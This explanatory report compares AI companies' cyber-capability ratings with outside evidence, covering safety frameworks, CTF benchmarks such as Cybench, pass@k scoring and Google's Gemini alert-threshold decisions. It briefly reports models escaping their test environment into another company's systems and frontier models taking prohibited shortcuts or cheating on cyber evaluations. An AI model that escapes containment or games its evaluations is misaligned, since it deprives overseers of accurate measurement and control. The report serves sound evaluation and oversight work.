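# Company ratings of AI models' hacking abilities compared with independent evidence

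## What a company's cyber rating claims, and what outside evidence can test

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous skills, including hacking, before release. Most of the large developers have published a safety framework, in which the company lists the abilities that worry it, defines levels for each, and commits to precautions once a model reaches a level. A cyber rating is a developer's published judgment of which level in its own framework a model's hacking ability reaches. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has two cyber levels, High and Critical. Google has one, with an early-warning flag below it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has no cyber level in its main safety policy, though it tests for hacking skill and in April 2026 kept a model off general release largely because of that skill.

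The practice is new, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that cyber thresholds can be hard to set and evaluate, although every member firm names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Each company writes its own levels, runs most of the tests and announces the result, so anyone checking a rating has to look for evidence elsewhere.

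### Terms from computer security

A zero-day is a software vulnerability unknown to the people who maintain the software. An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability to gain access or control. If a door lock opens when someone jiggles the handle a certain way, the faulty lock is the vulnerability and the jiggle is the exploit. A model may find a vulnerability but fail to exploit it, or exploit one that it did not find itself. A hardened target is a system with current protections switched on and no weakness planted for the test.

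Other terms describe the tests themselves. A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a hacking puzzle in which the solver recovers a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable program or system, so a solution is guaranteed to exist. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker must chain many steps to reach a goal, and breaking in is only the start. A safeguards-off test examines a model with its refusals and misuse filters disabled. It measures the model's underlying ability rather than what the model will do for customers, who use it with those safeguards on.

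### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets the levels now in use. They concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Ordinary online fraud falls well below that threshold.

Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating operations from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant ...", roughly the flaws that would be useful in a real attack. The worry is that familiar kinds of attack would become much more common.

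The Critical level is harder to reach, and a model can qualify in either of two ways. Using tools but without human intervention, it can find zero-days of every severity and turn them into working exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Or, given only a broad goal, it can devise new attack strategies and carry them out from start to finish against hardened targets. OpenAI reserves this level for a new kind of threat, and its examples include a lone actor who could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

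It is unclear how hard a "reasonably hardened" target is, or how many systems count as "many". A critic writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the High wording "pretty vague" and the Critical bar extremely high. The critic objected more strongly to the word "automating", because a model could make human hackers far more productive well before it automates anything, which would also be alarming. OpenAI introduces its two routes to High with "including by", which makes them examples, so such a model could still be rated High. But an outsider cannot tell in advance whether OpenAI would rate it that way.

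OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical. A Low model helped attackers only with side tasks such as translation. A Medium model made human operators markedly more productive at key steps of an attack, for instance more than twice as productive. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no operational part in its work. That reason is slightly odd, because under the 2023 rules OpenAI could release a model only if its cyber rating was Low or Medium once safeguards were in place. In the 2025 text OpenAI added that its evaluations had so far found even its most advanced models, without safeguards, incapable of posing severe risks in areas like cybersecurity.

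The April 2025 revision kept the names High and Critical but changed what they require. In 2023, Critical required zero-day exploits "across all software projects"; it now requires them only in many critical systems. High used to require that a model either carry out a complete operation from a detailed plan or produce rare, valuable exploits, such as one that takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner. Both thresholds now appear lower, so ratings from before and after the revision are not on the same scale.

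### Google's single level and its alert threshold

Google published its framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times since, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has one cyber level, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches this level if it gives attackers enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

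OpenAI describes what a model does, while Google describes what happens in the world as a result. Google's version covers the case the critic worried about, a model that multiplies what human hackers can do. But it is harder to test, because nobody can observe an increase in expected harm the way an outsider can observe a model breaking into a system. Judging that increase depends on assumptions about who the attackers are and how well everyone else defends.

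The alert threshold is set below the dangerous level itself. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the idea along with the first framework, which called for tests run often enough to warn that a model is approaching a dangerous level before it gets there. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. The plan usually centres on extra protections, but if Google judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the level, it may consist of updating the alert threshold. That is defensible if the threshold was set too low, but it also means that the threshold can change from one model to the next. The 2026 version of the framework added a tier of lower "tracked" levels for some other risks, but none for cyber.

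### Anthropic's policy without a cyber threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 2026, lists four thresholds, none of which is about hacking. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. Another covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could carry out serious sabotage, and the last covers the automation of research.

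Apart from its scaling policy, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy Californian law, that covers cyber offence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also gives the model's cybersecurity skills as the main reason for withholding it from general release, and notes that the decision did not stem from the scaling policy's requirements. Anthropic therefore acted without a formal cyber level, but outsiders have no threshold in the scaling policy against which to check its judgment. Amazon and smaller developers set their own thresholds.

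Companies could set a threshold that is easier to check. The research group METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for an imaginary developer, sets one cyber tier at the point where a model succeeds half the time on offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Anyone with the challenges, the human timings and the model could test that. However, a model might solve eight-hour challenges and still fail against a hardened target, and METR does not present its template as the state of the art.

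### Who decides, and what a rating sets in motion

OpenAI first runs automated tests, and for each one it sets in advance a score that indicates a model may have reached a given level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study, which may include work by outside evaluators. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI reserves the right to make a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so the test scores alone don't determine the decision. Google leaves the acceptance of risk to "the appropriate governance function" and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether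 a risk assessment is adequate, but the board and an oversight trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

If OpenAI rates a model High, it must secure the model against theft, put safeguards against misuse in place before release, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely in-house. Possible safeguards include refusals, monitoring, and restricting access to users the company trusts. If a model is rated Critical, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

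OpenAI may relax its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the competitor. Google also considers what other publicly available models can do. Two models with the same rating may therefore be released with different safeguards, depending on what was already on the market.

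Stelling and colleagues looked for this sort of flexibility across the industry. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. They found that phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" recur at the decisive points, and that seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The study graded written promises, and companies' actual conduct may be better or worse. It also predates the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google's documents. Even so, it suggests that a reader of these frameworks often cannot predict what a company will do.

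Companies still define their own levels, but violating their own frameworks can now have legal consequences. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar requirement for companies that sign it. OpenAI (2026) responded with a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

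### Three claims that one word can blur

A "High" rating can mean that testers saw the model do what the rating describes, or something close enough to conclude that it can. It can also mean that the company cannot rule the ability out. Readers often take the rating to mean that the released model is dangerous, but that also depends on the model's safeguards.

A precautionary, or "cannot rule out", rating means that a company treats a model as having reached a level without having shown that it has. The clearest example is from August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in a coming model called Astra. It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI made a stronger claim about the same level in *Path to Astra*, saying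 it believed that the model meets the threshold. OpenAI had taken a weaker stance in December 2025, when it was planning "as though each new model could reach" High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). This was preparation and did not rate any particular model.

Precaution has a sound technical basis. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may draw out more later. For the same reason, an outside test in which a model fails to break into a hardened system shows only that it failed with those tools and that budget, while a successful break-in shows that the ability exists. Outside evaluators can therefore show that a rating was too low much more easily than that it was too high, and a precautionary rating is nearly impossible to refute unless the model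 falls far short of it.

Judging whether a released model is dangerous requires different evidence. OpenAI's 2023 framework scored each model before and after safeguards, so a Medium rating after safeguards applied to the product. Since 2025, OpenAI has rated the ability and judged the safeguards in a separate report. When it releases a model rated High today, it is claiming both that the model has the ability and that the safeguards keep the risk of severe harm low enough. A high score in a test run without safeguards is evidence only about the first claim.

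OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores may measure different things, even on the same test, because the companies may test different versions of their models. OpenAI's capability tests use a version that almost never refuses. Anthropic has a comparable "helpful only" version, but the results in its Mythos Preview document come from the model with safeguards unless the document states otherwise. Testing without safeguards also carries a risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes models that got out of their test environment and into another company's systems during such testing.

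### Degrees of independence

Outside evidence ranges from public puzzles to real crimes, and some of it is much more independent than the rest. It can be sorted by asking who chose the test, who gave access to the model, who paid, and who decided what to publish. The table gives the usual answers, though individual cases differ.

| Evidence | Who chose the test | Who gave access | Who paid | Who decides on publication |
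|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Hired evaluator, such as the firm Irregular | Evaluator, often with the developer | Developer | Developer, as a rule | Depends on their arrangement |
| AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute | The institute | Developer, by cooperation | The public | The institute, which releases some results |
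| Public benchmark | The researchers who built it | Nobody's leave needed once a model is public | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it |
| Competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency | The agency | Teams bring their own systems | Largely the public | The agency and the teams |
| Flaws that software maintainers confirm | Nobody; the software is real | Whoever ran the model, often its developer | Whoever ran the search | Maintainers confirm; the finder picks what to announce |
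| Misuse by attackers | The attackers | The attackers obtain it | The attackers | Often the developer that caught them |

Lack of access limits outside testing more than anything else. Before release, only the developer can provide the model, and if the model's parameters stay private, only the developer can ever provide a version without safeguards. Outsiders need that version to test a claim about ability, because with only the public product they may mistake a refusal for a lack of skill. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, for testing that covered cyber. OpenAI commits to outside capability tests when it judges that a release warrants deeper study, and then only "when available and feasible". Under METR's template, by contrast, outside evaluators would normally receive the most capable versions, including ones with minimal safeguards. In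 a later policy paper, published in October 2026, OpenAI asked governments to strengthen public institutions that evaluate models before release.

Developers sometimes run tests that outsiders designed. Anthropic's red team, the staff who probe its models for dangerous abilities, ran the public benchmark Cybench on Mythos Preview. In such cases the developer does not write the questions, but it chooses the set-up, marks the answers and reports the score. Such a test is still better than a private one, because others can repeat it once they have the model.

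Anthropic has a useful written standard for the independence of outside reviewers of its risk reports. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and it should not be a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. An evaluator funded entirely by contracts from AI developers would fail this standard, however careful its work. Reviewers may publish their criticisms, apart from confidential details. But a model's hacking ability alone does not make such a review compulsory. Anthropic requires one only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, or when its oversight trust asks for one.

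If AISI publishes nothing about a model, readers can't infer that the model did well or badly. When maintainers confirm a flaw that a model found, they establish that it is real, which no puzzle can do. But their confirmation doesn't show how many false leads the model produced, how much a human helped or what the search cost. Reports of misuse are the most direct evidence about a model as released, because attackers face whatever safeguards the public version has. However, these reports cover only attackers who were caught, and the company describing the attack is often the one that made the model.

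## Cybench and other capture-the-flag tests

Cybench is a public benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks that outsiders can run. Anthropic has reported Cybench scores for several of its models, and Amazon also uses the benchmark. The strongest models now solve every Cybench task that Anthropic runs, so the scores no longer show which of them is better at hacking.

### How the tasks work

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) draws its tasks from four hacking competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Earlier public sets used puzzles for high-school or university students, and the Stanford team wanted professional-level ones. The tasks fall into six categories, including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves from its compiled form).

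The model receives a short description, some files and a Linux machine with hacking tools. It types commands and reads the output until it submits a flag or runs out of turns. A program then checks the flag against the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured each puzzle's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. These times record what people actually did, whereas competition organisers usually rate a puzzle's difficulty before anyone has tried it. But each is the winning time in a race between teams, so a typical expert working alone would probably need longer. Times from different competitions are also hard to compare.

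Most of the tasks were too hard for the models of 2024, so the researchers also divided them into subtasks. These are questions that lead towards the flag, such as which file contains the flaw, and a model earns partial credit for answering them correctly. OpenAI's o1-preview earned 47% of the subtask credit but solved only 10% of the tasks without that guidance.

The 2024 scores are now only of historical interest. The best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks on a single unguided attempt. No unguided model solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. This sharp cut-off suggested that human solving time also predicts how hard a task is for a model.

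### Anthropic's scores reach the maximum

Anthropic's reports show how quickly this changed. In late 2025 Anthropic reported a score of 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 82% of the tasks on an average attempt. In February 2026 it reported 0.93 for Opus 4.6 and called the benchmark saturated, because the best models scored too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them. It said the same when Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.90. Anthropic's April 2026 document on Mythos Preview repeated the older scores alongside the new model's.

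| Model | Score as first reported | Tasks run at the time | Score in the April 2026 document (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 39 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 37 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.93 | 37 | 1.00 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.00 | 35 | 1.00 |

Anthropic explained that it had caught grading errors that marked some successful answers as wrong, and had dropped some tasks because of limits in its testing infrastructure. In February, it had given Opus 4.5 a score of 0.79 on 37 tasks. The model's April score was ten points higher, while the April gap between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 was only seven points. Anyone who compares scores from different Anthropic documents may therefore mistake a change in grading for a change in ability.

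Outside testers have obtained lower scores. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46% of 35 Cybench tasks, compared with the 60% Anthropic reported. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the median model recovered the flag in 36% of its Cybench runs.

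These results don't refute Anthropic's. Milner and colleagues stopped each attempt once it had cost $3, which may have cut off many that would have succeeded, and their six models included cheaper open-weight ones. Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. When Zhang and colleagues gave models a more flexible terminal in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best-of-three score rose from 17.5% to 20%, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%. A Cybench score therefore reflects a model's tools and budget as well as the model itself, so a company trying to find the limit of a model's ability has good reason to provide good tools and a large budget.

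By April, Anthropic considered Cybench "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models, and it was deciding whether to keep reporting CTF results. By its own figures, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 1.00 on Cybench, so the benchmark didn't distinguish them. But on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities in real open-source software, Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Mythos Preview scored 0.83.

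### One attempt or several

A CTF score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Researchers write "pass@1" for the chance of success on a single attempt and "pass@k" for the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a task 20% of the time, the chance that it fails 12 times in a row is 0.8¹², or about 7%. It therefore solves the task at least once in 12 tries about 93% of the time, and at least once in 30 tries 99.9% of the time. A company could truthfully report that this model solves the task 20% of the time or almost always, depending on how many tries it allows.

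A model's attempts at a task may all fail for the same reason, such as lacking the one idea that a puzzle requires, so more tries may not help. If model A solves half the tasks in a benchmark every time and never solves the others, while model B solves every task half the time, both have a pass@1 of 50%. On pass@12, model A still scores 50%, but model B scores nearly 100%.

Developers have not settled on one measure:

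- Anthropic reports Cybench as pass@1, averaged over 30 attempts per task for most recent models and 10 for Mythos Preview. For its own CTF challenges, which it designed to be harder than public ones, it reported pass@30 for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.
- OpenAI reports professional-level CTFs as pass@12, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). For CVE-Bench, a public test of attacks on web applications with known flaws, it uses pass@1.

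OpenAI runs each CTF task 16 times and records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt). It is unclear what "best set" means. If OpenAI picks the best 12 of the 16 attempts, one success in 16 is enough to pass, and the model in the example above would pass about 97% of the time.

Academic papers also vary in how many attempts they allow. Zhang and colleagues used a single attempt for their main results and the best of three when they compared set-ups. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) averages the Cybench scores from three runs and lets the model submit up to three answers in each.

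Which measure matters more depends on the attacker. Someone who can retry easily and unnoticed needs only one success, so pass@12 or pass@30 is the better guide. Pass@1 is better for someone who must avoid detection, because every failed attempt is a risk. OpenAI gives this as one reason for using pass@1 on CVE-Bench. Anthropic says a model that succeeds only once in many tries may be little use to a novice who needs it to do everything, but could still help an expert. Retrying is also unusually easy in a CTF, because the flag shows immediately which attempt worked.

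### What solving a puzzle leaves out

Every CTF puzzle has a solution, and Zhang and colleagues attached a working one to each Cybench task. But a person searching real software may spend weeks on code that contains no useful flaw. The target in a CTF is also small, often a single program or server, and nobody defends it, so a model can keep trying after conspicuous failures. An intruder who sets off an alarm in a company's network may be thrown out.

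OpenAI acknowledges most of this. It says its CTFs test isolated technical skills along attack paths scripted in advance. They leave out other parts of running a campaign, such as deceiving people, coordinating many steps and adapting when defenders respond. OpenAI therefore treats strong results on its CTFs, CVE-Bench and its own cyber range as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites two studies that suggest how much these omissions matter. In one, AI agents scored 0.41 on average when researchers marked each stage of an attack separately, but agents working alone completed fewer than 6% of the full attacks. In the other, every agent failed all the tasks that involved getting past a web firewall. The best models have since improved on full attacks, and outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated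 attack on a corporate network, though nobody was defending that network either.

### Remembered answers and shortcuts

A correct flag does not prove that the model carried out the attack. Milner and colleagues examined 1,435 attempts at 240 puzzles from four benchmarks, including Cybench. They had two AI models check the log of each attempt for a real exploit before the flag appeared. They found one for 62% of the flags recovered on Cybench, the lowest share of the four benchmarks, and for up to 87% on the others. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 cases and agreed with most of the verdicts.

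Counting only the flags backed by an exploit lowered every model's score by roughly a fifth. This count is probably too strict, because the researchers checked by hand 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning and found that the models had worked out 115 of them and recalled only nine from memory. The stricter count also changed the models' ranking, though much less on Cybench than on some of the other benchmarks.

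Memorisation is still a concern with any fixed set of public puzzles. When Zhang and colleagues built Cybench, nearly half its tasks were newer than the training data of all but one of the models they tested. All 40 tasks are now at least two years old, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that competitors and organisers have published solutions to many of them.

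*CTFusion* (2026) argues for testing models in live competitions, which avoid this problem. Milner and colleagues cite its finding that agents scored 14.4% on an older public benchmark but 6.3% in live events. Some of that difference may come from harder puzzles in the live events, so it is an imperfect measure of how much the models remembered.

CAISI also searched its old test logs for runs in which models had found answers they were not meant to have. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that such runs made up at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs. This is far below the share of flags that Milner and colleagues could not match to an exploit, but their count included flags that a model had legitimately worked out without a visible attack, while CAISI looked for improper solutions.

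AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, reports that every frontier model the institute examined attempted prohibited shortcuts in some cyber tasks. An attempt raises a score only if it succeeds and nobody notices, but checking the flag automatically is no longer enough. Someone also has to check how the model got it. AISI reviews the logs by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected shortcut has inflated them. The extra work delays results and can invalidate them. AISI says the problem significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

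Automatic grading can also understate a model's ability, as Anthropic's grading errors did. A published CTF score is therefore more credible if the tester explains how it checked both successes and failures.

### An early signal that has weakened

CTFs remain popular partly because they are cheap. At the limit of $3 per attempt that Milner and colleagues used, ten attempts at all 40 Cybench tasks would cost at most $1,200. Testers can also run the same tasks on each new model and mark them the same way, which would be much harder with a search for unknown flaws in real software.

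The tests also allow comparison with people. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), of Palisade Research, entered GPT-5 in elite live competitions. In one of the hardest events of the year, it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human field. The puzzles were new, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The teams in 24th and 26th place were ranked third and seventh in the world, but teams of that rank would normally place higher and may not have been at full strength.

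Graded tests were useful as a warning while models were still failing many of them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks models' progress from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023, which require less than a year of experience, to expert-level tasks in 2025, which typically require more than ten years. OpenAI's models went from scoring 27% to 76% on the company's own CTFs during 2025, before it first treated a model as High.

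The best argument for CTFs is that a model that can't solve a small, undefended puzzle with a known answer is unlikely to break into a hardened target. For this reason, Anthropic regarded its challenges on exploiting insecure programs as a way to rule out serious ability. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 still failed to solve two of seven such challenges after 30 attempts at each. By April, Mythos Preview had saturated nearly all of Anthropic's CTF-style tests.

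Once a model passes every test, a company can no longer use the results to rule out a level, and a precautionary rating becomes more likely. The scores also don't help much in deciding between levels. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High, but it did no better on professional CTFs than the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex.

Saturated tests can also make a strong model look ordinary. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* argues that this happened when people first compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Scores on many of the benchmarks they used were close to the maximum, which hid how much better the final version of Mythos Preview was at developing exploits.

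Harder tests can again show differences between models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a suite that uses real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Stronger models could still score much higher. Irregular carried out the evaluation with OpenAI, so the results are not fully independent.

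## Google's early-warning flag on Gemini models

In June 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, had reached the alert threshold for Google's cyber level but not the level itself. It reported the same result for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. As of July 2026, it had not judged any Gemini model to have reached the level. Google published test scores for its 2025 decisions, but its 2026 model cards contain only the verdicts.

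Under Google's June 2025 definition, a model reached the level if its help cut the money or effort needed for high-impact attacks at least tenfold. That is a demanding standard, because any phase the model can't help with limits the total saving. If that phase takes a fifth of the money or effort, the total can fall at most fivefold, however good the model is at everything else.

### How Google chose the challenges

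*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built the tests. The researchers began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat analysts, and detailed records of past breaches. From these they picked seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. For each kind they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, skill or money. Speeding up a stage that is already easy changes little, but a model that makes a bottleneck much easier or less expensive could allow many more people to carry out the attack.

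The researchers then tested those bottleneck skills with 50 CTF challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. Two were trivial, 8 easy, 28 medium and 12 hard, and the hard ones would challenge even experienced practitioners. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50, including one of the hard ones. It succeeded 40% of the time on challenges about staying hidden, but only about 6% of the time on those about exploiting vulnerabilities.

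Tests chosen this way reflect real attacks better than puzzles borrowed from a competition. The method is weaker at showing how much cheaper attacks would become if a model solved the challenges. Rodriguez and colleagues proposed a score for cost savings, but their reported results for Gemini were mostly solve rates. For a later model, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years. One or two experts per attack estimated what each phase had cost, and Google estimated how much of that phase AI could take over. Those estimates helped Google interpret the scores, but no published formula converts six solved challenges into a percentage saved.

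### The decision on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google first tested the model on hacking challenges, letting it type commands and run Python scripts. The model got many attempts at each challenge, and Google counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. On an older set of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, it solved 74 of 76 easy challenges, 11 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. This set was of little use for measuring progress because most of its challenges were either too easy or too hard. On the newer set, the model solved 7 of 8 easy challenges, 14 of 28 medium ones and 6 of 12 hard ones.

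Google then compared the results with the alert threshold and found that the model had passed it. Google did not publish the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether solving five hard challenges would also have been enough. There may be no single pass mark, because under the current framework Google can base an alert threshold on expert assessments and other information as well as test scores.

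After Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the threshold, Google examined whether it had also reached the level itself. Google concluded that it had not, because the model struggled with many of the hard challenges, which Google considered the most like real attacks. But Google thought a revision within the next few months might reach the level. In response, it planned to test cyber ability more often and speed up work on safeguards. No model reached the level in the extra tests, and Google kept Gemini 2.5 Pro on the market.

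The scoring was lenient, because a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded once in dozens of attempts. Google first reported 30 to 50 attempts per challenge for Gemini 2.5 Pro and later reported 100, but both times it said the model had solved 6 of 12 challenges. Lenient scoring makes sense for an early warning, since missing a real danger could be much worse than doing some extra testing after a false alarm.

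### Gemini 3 Pro and a harder test

Five months later, in November, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reported that the new model had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges. Google said the early-warning flag was still in effect. It also said the model could not complete any of 13 new challenges from start to finish, and concluded that the model remained below the level the flag warns about.

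Google had developed the new set with the same outside firm because it expected the old one to become too easy. Most of the old challenges test one isolated task, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. The new ones require the model to complete a whole attack, for example by exploring a network, breaking in, mapping what lies behind and breaking in again.

The jump from 6 to 11 probably overstates the model's improvement. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro a web search tool and let it take more steps per attempt, and it acknowledged that these changes prevent a strict comparison with earlier models. Google also redefined the level in September 2025, between the two verdicts. It dropped the tenfold saving and based the level on expected harm, as it still does.

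This doesn't mean that Google made the test harder to avoid a positive result, since a test with 11 of 12 challenges solved can't measure much further improvement, and real attackers do have to chain their steps together. But the score of zero is better evidence against automation than against uplift, the help that a model gives to human attackers. A model that completed all but one stage of an attack would score zero on that challenge but still save a person a lot of work. Google made a similar point in June 2025, when it said that poor results on its older CTFs could rule out full automation but not uplift, because people might still work faster on phases the tests didn't cover. It has not published how far Gemini 3 Pro got in each of the 13 attacks.

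Google's rules also allow a precautionary rating. Google initially gave one to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but concluded after further analysis that the model was below the relevant level. It rated Gemini 3 Pro simply "not reached" for cyber, but still launched the model with cyber safeguards as a precaution, including filters and training to refuse concrete help with attacks.

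### Verdicts without scores

Google DeepMind reported in the model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) that the model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro and had again reached the alert threshold but again not the critical capability level. The company didn't give a cyber score, although the same table has numbers for the model's ability to do AI research. Readers therefore can't tell whether Gemini 3.1 Pro completed any of the 13 attacks that Gemini 3 Pro had failed to complete.

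For the two cheaper models that followed, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind relied mainly on its assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning that the Flash models were not materially more capable in the areas its framework covers. It also ran additional cyber tests on both, because earlier models had reached the threshold, and found both below the level.

| Model | Report or card | Hard challenges solved | Alert threshold | Cyber level |
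|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 6 of 12 | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 11 of 12; 0 of 13 in the new set | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No score in the card | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | No score in the card | Not stated | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | No score in the card | Not stated | Not reached |

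The missing scores matter most for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scored 49% on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, compared with 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model can improve greatly at coding without reaching a threshold for hacking, which is a different skill, but a gap this large makes the results of the extra cyber tests more important to readers.

In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) also presented Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model specialised for security work. Google's Big Sleep team, which uses AI to look for flaws in real software, built a test of how well models find serious vulnerabilities in complex programs such as web browsers. On this test, the specialised model with its safeguards off did significantly better than both ordinary Flash models. An assessment of a general model therefore doesn't show how capable a version adapted for security work would be.

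### Gemini 4 Argon

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's next flagship on 30 September and named cyber defence as one of its main uses. Google gave it first to a select group of trusted defenders through what it calls the Fairwind Program, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that these users got the model without its cyber guardrails and that developers, businesses and consumers were to get access later.

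Google can give a model to a small number of trusted testers before fully assessing it, provided it judges that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached the level. A restricted launch therefore does not show that a model has reached the level.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is much longer than the earlier model cards. Its cyber chapter alone is about seven pages long and includes an assessment against the cyber level and a section on independent testing. Google separately assessed how well the model's cyber safeguards resist attempts to bypass them.

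### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can't rerun the challenges behind these verdicts. Pattern Labs kept them private so that models could not have learned the answers in training, which is an advantage over Cybench. The 76 easy puzzles in Google's older suite were public, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved nearly all of them. By November 2025 Google had retired that suite because it added little. This was reasonable, but it removed the only tests that anyone could easily repeat.

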